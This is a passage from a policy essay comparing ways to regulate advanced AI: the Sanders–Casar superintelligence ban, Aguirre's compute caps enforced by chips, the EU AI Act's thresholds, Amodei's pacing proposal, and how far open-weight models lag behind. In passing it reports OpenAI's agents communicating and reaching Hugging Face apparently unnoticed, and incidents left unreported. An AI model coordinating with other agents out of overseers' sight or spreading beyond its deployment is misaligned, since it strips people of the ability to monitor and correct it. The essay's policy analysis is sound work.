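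Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent, which closes an obvious loophole for open-weight models. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which assumes that developers know how to remove them. The unlearning experiments suggest that they often don't, at least for a finished model, and no agency could remove anything from copies that people had already downloaded.

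The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. It had not become law by early December, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027. Casar wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Some of the bill's critics support strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

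### Limits based on computing power

A regulator can count computing operations more easily than it can define deception. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The *Deep Ignorance* models each had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train. That is about 1/440 of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply.

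In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on computing power. Companies would report any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations in total or ran at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Governments would forbid any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ operations to produce, including training, and would limit running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed limit matters because a company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs.

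Enforcement would start with advanced AI chips, which only a handful of companies make. Aguirre argues that these chips could carry security features like those in modern phones. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. Cryptographic records could show how much computing went into a model without revealing the model.

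The weakness of a computing cap is that it measures ability only indirectly. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may require a lower cap, and that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller groups of chips under the rules. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. To keep holding ability at the same level, the cap would have to fall as well:

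cap after t years = 10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above Aguirre's initial reporting threshold. Many more organisations could afford to train at that level, so enforcement would have to cover far more than a few large companies.

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing this threshold is not in itself prohibited, but the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The EU has been able to fine AI providers up to 3% of global revenue since 2 August 2026, according to the business site Enterprise DNA.

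This system depends heavily on what companies report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about which incidents count. A company could therefore comply with a narrow reading of the Act without telling regulators about the agents most likely to cause trouble.

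| | What it restricts | How a breach would come to light | What it could catch by mistake | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and for a time all large training runs | Tests of a system's abilities, and plans that companies submit | Useful models already on the market | Introduced in Congress, not law |
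| Aguirre's computing caps | Total computing behind an output, and running speed | Company reports and records from chips | Large systems with no dangerous ability | Proposal |
| EU AI Act threshold | Nothing outright, but large models bring extra duties | Notices and incident reports from providers, and checks by the Commission | Large, harmless models, unless the provider wins an exception | In force, with fines available |

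Narayanan and Kapoor criticised thresholds of this kind in 2024 because policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a number. A computing threshold also takes no account of data filtering, so two models of the same size count equally even if only one was trained on dangerous virology. A rule based on precursor traits would distinguish between them, but only if regulators had reliable tests for those traits.

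### Schemes that combine the two

Liability can influence how developers build models without dictating the design. Aguirre would impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if nobody can prove it was careless, on systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of those properties or was safe and controllable. It would face a lower standard of liability for a highly capable system that only answered questions than for an agent with the same knowledge. That would give companies a financial reason to build something closer to Bengio's Scientist AI. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and Aguirre agrees that liability can't replace regulation for risks on that scale.

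Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed another combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

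These proposals cover the period when a company is already using a powerful model internally, which both ordinary rules on use and approval before release can miss. An on-site evaluator might have noticed OpenAI's agents communicating before they reached Hugging Face. The waiting period would give people time to study a model before its faults could influence its successor. But whoever enforces the rule would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and what counts as helping, and AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

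David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Anthropic has an interest in rules that resemble its existing practices. That is a reason to have someone else write the details, but it doesn't show that outside testing is useless.

Some governments already limit both how models are built and how they are used. China tests models' unfiltered answers and also requires services to screen what users ask. In June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to restrict who could use two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a government can sometimes restrict deployment without a new AI law.

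### Why one developer's restraint does not bind the others

A restriction protects the public only if people can't get the same ability somewhere else. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did not change what DeepSeek's model can do. The danger from misuse therefore depends on the least restricted capable model. With misalignment, one careless developer may be enough to put the public at risk if its system can cause damage far beyond the company.

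A developer that holds back can also lose customers, staff and influence. Several leaders say they would accept this if others held back too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. It also quotes Amodei as saying he is "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

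A simple model shows what such statements imply. The invented numbers below are how good each outcome is for one developer.

| The developer's choice | Others hold back | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the developer thinks the others will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better when q is above one half, so good evidence that the others will hold back is enough to make the developer do the same without being forced.

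That evidence is hard to get when there are many developers. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. And if racing while others held back were worth 4 instead of 2, a developer would always do better by racing, however much it trusted the others, so penalties would be necessary. Chip records and inspections could supply evidence in the first situation and make penalties enforceable in the second.

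Voluntary promises have not provided much assurance. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause development in some circumstances, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The criticism is a little too strong for Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview, although holding back a product is easier than stopping development.

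A national law can bind companies in one country but not foreign developers. Some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each first decide that superintelligence is not in their interest. At the United Nations in September 2026, however, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that America was winning.

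### How far behind are open-weight models?

The cost of one country's restraint depends on how soon others catch up. For open-weight models, researchers estimate this by finding when a closed model first reached the score that the best open model has now:

lag = date the open model reached a score − date a closed model first reached it

| Who made the estimate | When, in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
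|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | July | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher | December | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that cover many kinds of work. An open model can be close to the frontier on average and further behind at hacking, particularly if its developer removed hacking material. The dates also matter, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the other two estimates but before Raschka's. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so the three-month figure depends on a single Chinese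 model.

The estimated lag can also change with the starting date. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated attacks, and its weights became public almost five months after Mythos 5's release. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in April, and if Preview could have done equally well, the lag was nearer seven months. Estimates that use only publicly available models leave out unreleased ones, so they probably understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

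The value of a few months depends on what defenders can finish in that time. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers get a security update each month. After three months, 12.5% are still vulnerable, and after six and a half months, about 1%. The longer delay would leave an attacker less than a tenth as many targets, though real updates are less regular than this. In biology, a few months might be enough to warn laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, but not to build new vaccine factories.

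How far foreign developers lag behind also limits how long a country can pause on its own. A 90-day pause before using a new model to build the next would use up a three-month lead if foreign developers kept their pace. They might slow down, since some of them learn from the leading models' answers and would have less to copy. The leading developers' unreleased models would also extend their lead somewhat.

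Legislation takes far longer than any of these delays. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began more than five years later. If a legislature waited for a dangerous closed model before drafting a law, it would probably still be debating the law when an open-weight equivalent appeared. A government can use a lag of three to seven months only if it has the powers, inspectors and tests in place before the closed model exists.
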